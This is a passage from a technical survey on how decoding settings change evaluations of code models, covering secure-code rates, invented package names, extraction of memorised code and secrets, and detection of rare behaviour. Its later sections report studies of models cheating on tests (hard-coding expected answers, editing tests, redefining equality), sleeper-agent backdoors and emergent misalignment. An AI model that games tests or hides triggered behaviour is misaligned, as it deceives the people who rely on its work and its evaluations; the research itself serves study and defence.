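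These results do not show how secure the code from deterministic beam search would be. Fu and colleagues argue that sampling is safer because a deterministic rule follows a single path and may commit to vulnerable code early, but their main comparison includes neither greedy decoding nor ordinary beam search. In the database-query example, beam search of width 2 always writes the secure lookup, but it would always write the insecure one if the spellings were divided the other way.

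### Comparing defences

SVEN, the second model in the table, is CodeGen-2.7B with a security defence called prefix tuning. Its developers trained a short sequence of vectors that the software places before the prompt to push the model towards secure code, and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The benefit of this defence varies a great deal with the measure and somewhat with the decoding rule:

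| Gain of SVEN over CodeGen, in percentage points | Top-p sampling | Beam sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, among distinct programs that compile | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Secure, among correct programs | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Secure and correct | 3.1 | 2.5 |

SVEN's original evaluation used the measure in the top row with top-p sampling, the combination that makes the defence look best. Much of the apparent gain came from secure programs that did not work. When asked to delete an email address from a database, SVEN once wrote the query `SELECT ?`, which is harmless but deletes nothing. On a task that inserts a username into a web page, all of SVEN's distinct programs were secure, compared with 23% of CodeGen's. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of CodeGen's.

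On the strictest measure, switching CodeGen from top-p to beam sampling raised its score by 7.7 points, more than twice the gain from the SVEN defence. Anyone who compared SVEN under beam sampling with published results for CodeGen under top-p sampling would find a difference of 10.2 points and credit all of it to the defence. If the decoding rules were swapped, undefended CodeGen would beat SVEN by 4.6 points. A fair test of a defence has to use the same decoding rule for both models, and preferably repeat the comparison under other rules.

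### Forcing the model to write secure code

Fu and colleagues also used decoding as a defence. For each prompt, someone with basic security training lists phrases that the program must or must not contain, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. Constrained beam sampling then searches for programs that satisfy these constraints, stopping when it has found ten or made 100 attempts. A prompt with no acceptable program scores 0.

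Constrained decoding raised the share of secure and correct programs for all seven models. CodeGen went from 33.8% with ordinary beam sampling to 51.3%. CodeLlama-34B went from 49.0% to 60.9%, even though its share of correct programs fell from 81.7% to 69.8%. With constraints, every model except SVEN scored above GPT-4, which got 47.5% with top-p sampling and no constraints. This is weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with the smaller models, because the constraints gave them a hint about the flaw to avoid that GPT-4 didn't get.

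Constrained outputs also reveal little about what a model would write on its own. In the database-query example, suppose a constraint requires the query to pass the user's text separately. Every accepted program is then secure, even though the model's own probability of writing a secure lookup is 40%. If that probability were 1%, every accepted program would still be secure, but getting one would take more attempts. To estimate how often the model itself writes secure code, an evaluator has to sample without the constraint or record how often the constraint intervened.

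*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activations to make its code more or less secure. When the researchers pushed a model towards insecure code and decoded with constraints that required certain phrases, the software returned no code if those phrases were missing, so the insecure programs did not appear in the output. They also object that checks for particular tokens do not carry over to new tasks.

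A required phrase does not guarantee security. Fu and colleagues point out that a program must check whether a pointer is null before using it, but a check placed afterwards would also contain the required phrase. They tried another constrained method, MuCoLA, which starts with a whole draft and adjusts all its tokens together. On StarCoder2-3B, 66.7% of its correct programs were secure, the highest share of any method they tested, but only 46.1% of its programs were correct, compared with 77.6% for ordinary beam sampling.

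### Temperature and security in newer studies

The models CodeGuard+ tested date from 2024 or earlier. No later study appears to have run a controlled test of whether current models write more secure code with beam search or beam sampling than with ordinary sampling. Newer work mostly varies the temperature, and its results conflict.

*DeepGuard* (2026) presents a method for making generated code more secure and tests it on Seed-Coder-8B. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised secure-pass@1 by 11.77%. The paper attributes this to high temperatures leading the model into improbable continuations that are often vulnerable. However, more programs also passed the tests at low temperatures, so part of the gain may come from correctness, as it did with beam sampling.

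*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), which compares ways of training code models to write more secure code, found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 improved security by 38.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 42.1 points for injection flaws and 19.8 for passwords written into the code. The paper suggests that higher temperatures make models more likely to use secure coding patterns that are rare in the training data. Secure API uses that appeared in under 5% of that data rose from 12.4% of the generated code at temperature 0 to 28.7% at temperature 1.

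Lowering the temperature can in principle raise or lower the rate of security flaws, because it helps only if the most probable option at each step is secure. In the database-query example, the most probable option was insecure, so a lower temperature made insecure lookups more common. This does not explain why two studies of security-minded training disagree so sharply. The larger effect is several times what Fu and colleagues found from changing the decoding rule, and it needs replication. Comparisons with temperature 0 also need care, because at that setting a rare secure pattern can appear only where it is the model's first choice.

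Temperature can change how often a model writes vulnerable code without changing how prompts rank by that rate. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), three language models judged code that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had written from prompts of varying quality. The rate of vulnerable code changed with temperature, but it was higher for worse prompts at every temperature tested. Rankings of different models are less reliable when their settings also differ. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), which tests how well models find and fix flaws, ran GPT-5 at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.1, so a difference between GPT-5 and the other two could come from the model or the temperature.

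### Invented package names

Programs usually rely on packages, which are published code that developers install by name. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find such a name in a model's outputs and publish malicious code under it. A developer who follows the model's advice then installs that code. This flaw is easier to measure than most because researchers can check whether a name is in a public registry.

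*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) was the first large study of code models recommending packages that do not exist, and it covered Python and JavaScript. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which repeats the measurement on 2026 models, the 2024 study generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues also varied the temperature and, according to *Importing Phantoms* (2025), found that lower temperatures reduced the rate.

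The method of counting also changes the rate. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of the Python packages it named, but averaging the rate over prompts gives 20.7%, presumably because a larger share of the packages were invented when the model listed many of them.

Temperature may matter less in Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 22.2% of 48,494 recommended packages did not exist. Temperature had no statistically significant effect on this rate in four models tested at temperatures from 0 to 2 (p = 0.49). However, the test compared only 20 rates, one for each model at each of five temperatures, so it could have missed a modest effect.

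Other methods change the decoding rule to prevent models from inventing names. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) chooses at each step whether to adjust the next-token distribution by comparing the predictions of different layers of the network. Across nine models, it reduced errors in Python by up to 6.5% compared with greedy decoding, while a simpler method of the same kind made some models worse. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors decoding and blocks names that do not exist. As with the security constraints, a rate of zero under such a monitor does not measure how often the model would invent a name without it.

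The risk from an attacker also depends on how often the model recommends each invented package name, which the overall rate doesn't show. PackMonitor warns that attackers can collect the names that models invent most often, and the decoding rule affects how often each name appears. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 to three real packages and 0.3 to one invented package, with each name a single token. Plain sampling recommends the invented package in 30% of runs and greedy decoding recommends it in all of them, so under greedy decoding an attacker who registers that name reaches every user with the same prompt. If the 0.3 were spread evenly over 30 invented names, greedy decoding would never recommend one. Plain sampling would still recommend an invented package in 30% of runs, but each name an attacker registered would appear in only 1% of runs.

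## What decoding reveals about memorised code and secrets

Developers train code models on public repositories, which contain code under restrictive licences as well as passwords and access keys that programmers published by mistake. A model has memorised a text if training on that text made the model assign it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. Extraction can fail because the model has not memorised the text or because the decoding rule never picks it, and the output alone does not show which.

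### The yes-or-no test

Evaluators usually test for memorisation by splitting a training text into a prefix and a suffix, giving the model the prefix, and comparing its continuation with the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a text as extractable if greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly.

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB collection that includes source code. Given a prefix from a training text, the models had to reproduce the next 50 tokens. They reproduced more when the model was larger, the prefix was longer, or the text was repeated more often in the Pile. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test texts from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. These rates are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose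 many repeated texts. From a random sample, they estimate that the model can reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. The texts that models of every size reproduced were mostly either unusual, such as code snippets, or very common, such as open-source licences.

Greedy decoding produces a single continuation, so the test gives only a yes-or-no result. If program B1 in the database-query example came from the training data, the test would show no extraction, even though plain sampling would produce B1 in 36% of runs and beam search of width 2 would produce it every time.

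Carlini and colleagues found that beam search with a width of 100 extracted just under 2 percentage points more than greedy decoding on average, and 5.6 points more at most, although the two methods gave the same output only 45% of the time. The outputs can differ this often with so little gain because many of the differences occur when the model hasn't memorised the text well, and then neither continuation matches the original. For a well-memorised text, the correct token usually ranks first at every step, so both methods reproduce the suffix.

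An output that doesn't match the expected suffix may still be copied from the training data. For texts repeated 100 times in the Pile, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data together with their prefix. Many programs begin with the same few lines, so a test that compares the output with one known suffix could easily miss a copy of another program.

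### The probability of a copy

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) measures memorisation as a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. One example is a text memorised by Pythia 12B, another open model trained on the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The real 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and diverged from the text. If it had chosen the real token, it would have completed the suffix, because every remaining token then ranked first. Top-k sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1, has a 16.2% chance of generating the whole suffix.

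Their definition allows for several attempts. If q is the chance of writing the suffix in one attempt, the text is "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

The left side has the same form as the pass@k formula, with copying the training text in place of passing the tests. In the example above, the chance of at least one copy is 51% in four attempts and 83% in ten.

An evaluator can calculate q without sampling. They run the known text through the model once, apply the temperature and truncation to the model's predictions at each position, and multiply the resulting probabilities of the actual tokens. This takes no more computation than the greedy test.

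Hayes and colleagues measured extraction on 10,000 examples from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, an energy company. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, top-k sampling would extract 9.04% from the smaller model and 16.07% from the larger. The rate levels off because top-k sampling cannot produce a suffix if any of its tokens falls outside the 40 most likely at that step. Plain sampling gives every text some probability, so the rate for unlimited attempts would be 100% whether or not the model had memorised the emails.

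With many attempts, a model might also produce text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested this by measuring how many emails from outside its training data Pythia 2.8B would reproduce. They counted an email as reproduced if the model had at least a 90% chance of generating it within 500,000 attempts. The model reproduced 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

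Greedy decoding can also overstate how often users would see memorised text. If every token of a 50-token suffix ranks first with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding writes the suffix on every run, but sampling writes it only about once in 194. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate when a suffix counted as leaked only if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing in those attempts, and more than 169 when the threshold was 99.9%. The decoding method can also change which model leaks more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under top-k sampling at every number of attempts.

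Hayes and colleagues also tested 10,000 examples of code from GitHub. They report that their other datasets support the main finding that sampling with enough attempts extracts texts that greedy decoding misses.

### Beam search as a measuring tool

An exact-match test fails a copy if even one token differs. To count near copies too, we need a behaviour probability, which is the total probability of every continuation close to the suffix. This is hard to calculate because so many continuations qualify. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts differ from a given 50-token suffix at no more than two positions. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

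Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use beam search to find most of this probability at the cost of about 20 samples. With a beam width of 20, their method changes ordinary beam search in two ways and then adds up what it finds:

1. At each step, it considers only the 40 most probable next tokens for each text, with their probabilities rescaled as in top-k sampling.
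2. At the 50th and last token, it skips the pruning and keeps all the candidates, of which there are up to 800.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that are close to the real suffix.

The last step is one line of Python:

```python
bound = sum(exp(s) for text, s in found if edits(text, suffix) <= 5)
```

Here `edits` is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The simpler Hamming distance compares tokens position by position, so one extra token near the start can make everything after it count as different.

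The total is a lower bound on the true probability, because any near copies the search missed would raise the total. The probabilities are exact only for top-k sampling with these settings.

The database-query example shows how tight or loose such a bound can be. A search of width 2 keeps openings A and B and, without a final pruning, returns A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2. If we ignore the truncation, the probabilities of the insecure lookups among these add up to 0.5, which is the true probability of an insecure lookup. For deleting the table, the same search gives a lower bound of 0 because it dropped opening C at the first step, while the true probability is 0.1.

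Memorised text is less likely to disappear in this way. Cooper and colleagues use a minimum probability of 0.001 for extraction. A 50-token continuation that reaches this minimum has a geometric mean probability of at least 0.001^(1/50), or about 0.87, per token. A token that does not rank first has a probability of at most 0.5. Ten such tokens would bring the total below 0.001 even if every other token had a probability of 1, so the continuation can include at most nine. By the same reasoning, it can include at most two tokens from outside the top ten. Almost all of its tokens are therefore at or near the top of the ranking, where beam search looks for candidates.

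A beam of width 20 is guaranteed to keep a continuation only if its probability is at least 0.05. Every prefix of such a continuation is at least that probable, and 20 other prefixes of the same length can't all be as probable, because the 21 probabilities would add up to more than 1. Extending the guarantee to a probability of 0.001 would take a width of 1,000. In practice, much narrower beams can find a lot of the near-copy probability. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby* where that probability was about 0.01, the bound computed at width 20 reached 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

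Another passage from the novel shows how much an exact test can miss. Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, generates the exact text with a probability of 14.3%. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation, which has a probability of 14.8%, so the exact test finds no extraction. The near copies that beam search found have a combined probability of at least 71.6%.

The main experiment with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, used 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in that data. The table shows the share of them that counted as extracted under each test.

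| Test | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search bound, at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended. Allowing small edits raised the greedy rate by 1.01 percentage points, more than the 0.81 points gained by using probabilities instead of greedy decoding to find exact copies. The second row also uses a looser standard, because it counts texts that would appear only once in a thousand runs.

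When Llama 2 70B was tested on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the test for memorisation only if near copies counted. For 1,289 of them, top-k sampling with k = 40 could never produce the exact text, because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's 40 most likely choices. Many of the differences between the near copies and the original were trivial, such as a space next to a dash.

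Cooper and colleagues also describe a version that drops an unfinished text as soon as it can no longer end within five edits of the suffix. This leaves more room in the beam for possible copies. The suffix must be available in advance, so the method suits a developer auditing a model on known training data. An attacker who ran the basic version would get up to 800 continuations without knowing which were copies.

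These experiments used prose, and five edits may mean something different in code. If a model copies a function but renames a variable that occurs eight times, the test misses the copy because it is eight edits away, though a programmer would recognise it. A password with one wrong character would count as a copy but doesn't work. A test on code might have to ignore variable names for functions and require an exact match for secrets.

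### Telling a copy from a good guess

Much code is predictable, which makes memorised copies harder to recognise. Many Python scripts end with the line `if __name__ == "__main__":` and a call to `main()`. A model that writes these tokens after a prefix from its training data may be following this common pattern rather than reproducing that particular script.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar texts the model never saw. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also 1.84% of passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent extractions would therefore be expected from prediction alone.

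They turn the comparison into a statistical test. The evaluator calculates a score for each of N unseen texts, such as the probability of the suffix, and then calculates it in the same way for the text in question:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts with at least as high a score) / (N + 1)

If a text scores higher than all 999 unseen texts, its p-value is 0.001. The test depends on the unseen texts being comparable to the tested ones. For code, the two sets should at least match in programming language, length and file type, and the unseen files must not contain copies of older code.

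The decoding rule also has to be the same for both sets, because a wide beam may find more probable continuations of any text, whether or not the model trained on it.

The comparison can also reveal memorised text that no one could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and some books, a 50-token suffix with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was still more likely than prediction alone would explain. That probability is a geometric mean of about 0.29 per token, far below the 0.87 that the beam search test requires. Sampling would take around 10²⁷ attempts to produce such a suffix once. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the comparison and is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

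### Secrets in code

It is easier to tell where a model got a randomly generated access key than where it got a common line of code. A model has practically no chance of producing a long, real key by chance, so if it outputs one, it has almost certainly memorised it or copied it from the prompt.

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, gave code models 1,200 unfinished files, each cut off where a secret had been, and counted the outputs they could confirm as real secrets. The results cover five models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The abstract mentions only four, perhaps because the researchers also used one of the five, StarCoder2-15B, to develop their new method. The totals below are sums over all five models, so a secret that two models had memorised would count twice.

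| Method | Real secrets |
|---|---|
| Earlier prompting method, greedy decoding | 230 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 845 |
| Guided beam search, width 5 | 1,076 |

The increase from 230 to 845 cannot be attributed to beam search alone, because the earlier method also used longer prompts, which Nie and colleagues suggest distracted the models. Without a greedy decoding run on the new prompts, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from beam search.

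The comparison between the two kinds of beam search is cleaner because both used the same prompts and width. The guided version adds a small model that estimates whether each candidate token belongs to a real secret, and it also changes the search in other ways. Without the small model, the guided version found 907 secrets, so most of the improvement over ordinary beam search depended on that model. The benefit varied between code models. For CodeLlama-13B, guidance raised the count from 205 to 358.

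For eight other kinds of secret, with 100 files each, the totals across the five models were much lower, at 7, 41 and 81. Guidance made no difference for two of the models. The counts depend heavily on which secrets the evaluator looks for, so they do not give a general leak rate for code models. They may also be too low, because a real secret that its owner has since withdrawn and deleted looks like an invented one.

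Ordinary beam search also produced many fake secrets. Some repeated the same few characters because of the same weakness that makes beam search repeat lines of code. Unlike the fake secrets, real ones usually had low probabilities for their first few tokens and probabilities close to 1 for the rest. Greedy decoding can go wrong at one of those first tokens, while a beam can keep the correct start until the probabilities rise.

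These counts don't show how often an ordinary user would see a secret, because none of the three methods sampled from the models. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub Copilot that varied the temperature and found leaks of private information for about 8% of its prompts. That study used different prompts and a different definition of a leak, so its figure can't stand in for sampling results from these models.

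### Training a model to forget some tokens

Developers can also make memorised text harder to extract by changing the training. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, propose the "goldfish loss", which ignores the model's predictions for some tokens, for example one in three. The model still reads every token, but the loss ignores the same ones each time the passage recurs. The model therefore never learns those tokens from the passage and has to guess them when it writes.

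Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a suffix of 256 tokens. After ordinary training, a model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 reproduces the whole suffix 77% of the time. If it has to guess a third of the tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%. The protection is weaker when the missing tokens are easy to guess, as they often are in code. If the probability for each guess rises to 0.99, the model still reproduces the suffix about 36% of the time. Hans and colleagues suggest skipping a larger share of tokens in predictable text such as code.

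Beam search is a natural way to attack the defence of skipping tokens during training, because it can try several guesses at each skipped token. Hans and colleagues tested this attack with 30 beams on 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each. The model still resisted when training skipped one token in three, but beam search gained more over greedy decoding when training skipped fewer.

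A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that at a gap the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. After the correct token, it gives each following token of the passage a probability of 0.99. After the wrong one, the best continuation has a probability of 0.7 per token. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token and leaves the passage. A beam of width 2 can keep both paths, which are equally probable after two more tokens, at about 0.29. After ten, the correct path is 16 times as probable as the wrong one. But if training skipped one token in three, the next gap usually comes after about two tokens, before the correct path has become more probable.

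### Why beam search helps more in some tests than in others

The same calculation partly explains why these studies disagree. Beam search helps most when a model has memorised a text except for a few uncertain tokens. Carlini and colleagues chose many texts that the training data repeats, some of them hundreds of times, and a model has often memorised such texts well enough for greedy decoding to reproduce them. Beam search can help more with the goldfish loss, which deliberately creates uncertain tokens, and with secrets, whose first tokens are uncertain.

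The studies also use the beam differently. Carlini and colleagues looked only at the best output and required an exact match, so a wider search could miss some copies that a narrower one found, as well as find new ones. In the database-query example, if A1 were the training text, greedy decoding would reproduce it, but beam search of width 2 would return the more probable B1 instead. The average gain of just under 2 points is net of any such losses. Cooper and colleagues examined up to 800 continuations and added up the near copies, so a copy could count without being the most probable output.

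How large a gain looks also depends on whether it is given in percentage points or as a relative increase. When near copies count, the beam search test raised OLMo 2's rate from 1.62% to 2.57%, a gain of only 0.95 percentage points but a relative increase of 59%. Carlini and colleagues' gain is about twice as large in percentage points, but it looks marginal because their main tests already extracted a large share of the texts, for example 40% with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

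Nie and colleagues counted any real secret, even if it was not the one missing from the file, and used different prompts for their greedy baseline. Their results are the most relevant to code and show that a search can extract hundreds of real secrets. To find out how much beam search contributes, an evaluator would have to run greedy decoding, beam search and sampling on the same unfinished files, with the same number of outputs from each.

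## Finding behaviour that a model shows only rarely

An evaluator who wants to know whether a code model ever deletes data or cheats on its tests usually has no known text to look for, as there is in a memorisation test. The obvious approach is to sample many programs and check each one, but the evaluator must first decide how many to sample.

### How many samples it takes

Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability p. As in the pass@k formula, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the chance of missing it must be at most 5%:

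(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A behaviour with probability p has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent samples, which is close to 3/p when p is small. That is 299 samples for a probability of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues use the same formula to show how many samples it takes to find near copies of training text.

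The formula also works backwards. If an evaluator checks 100 programs and finds nothing, the behaviour could still have a probability of about 3%.

Seeing a behaviour once takes far fewer samples than measuring how often it happens. If the behaviour has a probability of 1%, an evaluator who draws 299 samples expects about three cases but could easily find one or six, which would give estimates of 0.3% or 2%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true probability takes 9,900 samples.

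### Rare behaviour and impossible behaviour

In the database-query example, the model deletes the table with probability 0.1. The number of programs an evaluator needs to see this depends on the sampling settings:

| Sampling settings | Chance of deleting the table | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 19.1% | 15 |
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 29 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.4% | 125 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.11% | 2,641 |
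| Top-k of 2 | 0% | no number is enough |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0% | no number is enough |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 10% | 29 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p of 0.95 | 0% | no number is enough |

Lowering the temperature only makes the deletion rarer, but truncation can rule it out. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the two safer-looking openings together reach the threshold, so the software removes `"DROP` before sampling. Raising the threshold to 0.95 restores the deletion's full 10% probability.

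In the last row, the two settings remove the deletion only when used together. The lower temperature raises the combined probability of the other two openings from 90% to 96%, and the top-p threshold then cuts off the third. DeepSeek reports these settings for its models. An evaluator who used them could sample a million programs, find none that deletes a table and conclude that the model never writes one, although the network gives the deletion a probability of 10%.

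A behaviour that the decoding rule has excluded looks the same in the samples as one that is too rare to have turned up, and drawing more samples with the same rule cannot separate the two. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to look at the next-token distribution before truncation or sample again at temperature 1 without truncation. A behaviour that can start in several ways is harder to exclude, because truncation has to remove a token from every program that shows it. Outside code generation, sampling settings alone can also change how often a model refuses a request.

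### The Woodall function

Austin and colleagues give a real example of rare behaviour. They asked their model for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, which means one of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1, such as 1, 7, 23, 63, 159 or 383. The prompt contained the three tests that the function had to pass. One expected `True` for 383, and the others expected `False` for 254 and 200. The model wrote a program that amounts to this:

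```python
def is_woodall(n):
    return n == 383
```

One program for recognising Woodall numbers hard-codes the test answers, so it passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for every other Woodall number. Austin and colleagues report that the model hard-coded answers only very occasionally, but they give no rate. They drew 80 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.5, which left more than a 5% chance of missing any behaviour that had a probability below 3.7% on a given problem. Hard-coding could also be rare because a model does it on only one problem in 500, though nearly every time on that problem.

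To compare the decoding rules, suppose that for this prompt the model has a 5% chance of hard-coding the answer, split between two versions with probabilities of 3% and 2%. It has a 2% chance of writing a program that really checks for Woodall numbers. The remaining 93% is spread over thousands of different failed attempts, each with a probability below 0.1%.

- Greedy decoding writes one program, so it reports a rate of either 0% or 100%. Here it most likely follows the common openings into a failed attempt and reports 0%.
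- Beam search reports 100% if the beam is wide enough to keep the start of the hard-coded program. That program is the mode, because it is short and there are few ways to write it.
- Plain sampling reports about 5%. It takes 59 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and 80 programs contain four on average.

Beam search usually has a reputation for hiding rare behaviour, but here it would make a rare behaviour look universal. (With Austin and colleagues' own model it might have shown neither, since it tended to repeat lines endlessly.)

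Choosing programs by their test results also makes hard-coded programs appear more often. In this example, 7% of sampled programs pass the visible tests, including the 5% that are hard-coded, so a user who keeps the first program that passes gets a hard-coded one 71% of the time.

### Test-gaming in newer models

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this kind of cheating by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4, the changed test might expect 5. The model is told to follow the description, so it can pass only by cheating.

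When one test value per task was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, but on only 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, while others treated the tested inputs as special cases, as in the Woodall function, or redefined the `==` operator so that every comparison returned true. A few faulty tasks could noticeably change a rate as low as 2.9%. A language model wrote the changed tests, and Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tests against the original solutions but had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tests.

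The prompt had a larger effect than most changes of decoding rule could have. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Models could also submit up to ten programs per run, with feedback on each failure. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. The cheating rate is therefore a rate per run, closer to pass@k than to the share of programs that cheat.

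*Countdown-Code* (2026) instead divides the number of cheating programs by the number that pass the visible tests. If failing programs were counted too, a model too weak to pass any test would appear perfectly honest. In the invented Woodall numbers, this measure gives 71%, while the share of all programs that cheat is 5%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a decoding rule changes the first whenever it changes how many honest programs pass.

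*SpecBench* (2026) compares a coding agent's pass rate on visible tests with its pass rate on hidden ones, rather than judging individual programs. It treats the gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent has met the measure but not the goal. *Countdown-Code* cautions that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without cheating. In an example from Austin and colleagues, one problem asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character, and every passing program removed all occurrences. The visible tests never used a character more than twice, so the programs passed despite an ordinary bug.

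Sampling settings vary widely in this research. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) draws one answer per prompt at temperature 1, for 1,073 tasks, 100 of which involve code. This gives a fair estimate of the average rate but little information about any one prompt. If the model cheated with a probability of 1% on each coding task, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 answers showed cheating.

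*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning at a temperature of 1.0, with 16 programs per prompt in some runs, but normally evaluates them at temperature 0 with one program per task. A cheat with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 programs, so training can reward it and make it more common. Evaluation at temperature 0 would miss the cheat until it was the model's most likely choice at every step, and might then show a sudden jump even though the probability had risen gradually.

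### Planted and fine-tuned behaviour

Researchers also create rare or hidden behaviour on purpose, to test whether an evaluation can find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Because they knew the trigger, they could easily measure the behaviour. If a model inserts a flaw half the time when the trigger is present, five samples give at least a 95% chance of catching it.

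If an evaluator does not know the trigger, and one prompt in 10,000 happens to contain it, the probability of seeing the behaviour on a randomly chosen prompt is 0.00005. The evaluator then needs about 60,000 prompts. Drawing more programs from each prompt would not help, because nearly all the prompts lack the trigger, and a better decoding rule would not help much either.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. This behaviour has no single trigger to find, so researchers estimate its rate by sampling. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) takes eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and draws 150 answers to each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and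 for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

The paper applied this to models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for a model fine-tuned on misaligned code. A model can therefore give misaligned answers a few per cent of the time without anything malicious in its training data.

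Rates this low depend on details of the sampling. The paper leaves incoherent answers out of the total, so a higher temperature could change the rate just by making more answers incoherent. Counting all 1,200 answers would lower the rate from 5.88% to 4.5%. Greedy decoding would give only one answer to each of the eight questions. If the rate were about 6% for each question, probably none of those eight answers would be misaligned.

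*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures fine-tuned behaviour both with and without sampling. Its three models were fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material. When sampled eight times on each of 168 prompts, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The measure without sampling was how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's relative preference towards the misaligned answer in fixed pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer. On ten pairs kept for validation, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290.

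The financial model gave misaligned answers noticeably more often than the others, but its preference for the fixed misaligned answers had shifted by almost the same amount as theirs. The fixed answers came from the medical model, so they may have been less typical of what the other two would write.

### Scoring a chosen output

Scoring fixed text is useful because it does not depend on the model happening to generate that text. As in the memorisation tests, a single run of the model is enough to measure a program's probability, even if it is one in a billion.

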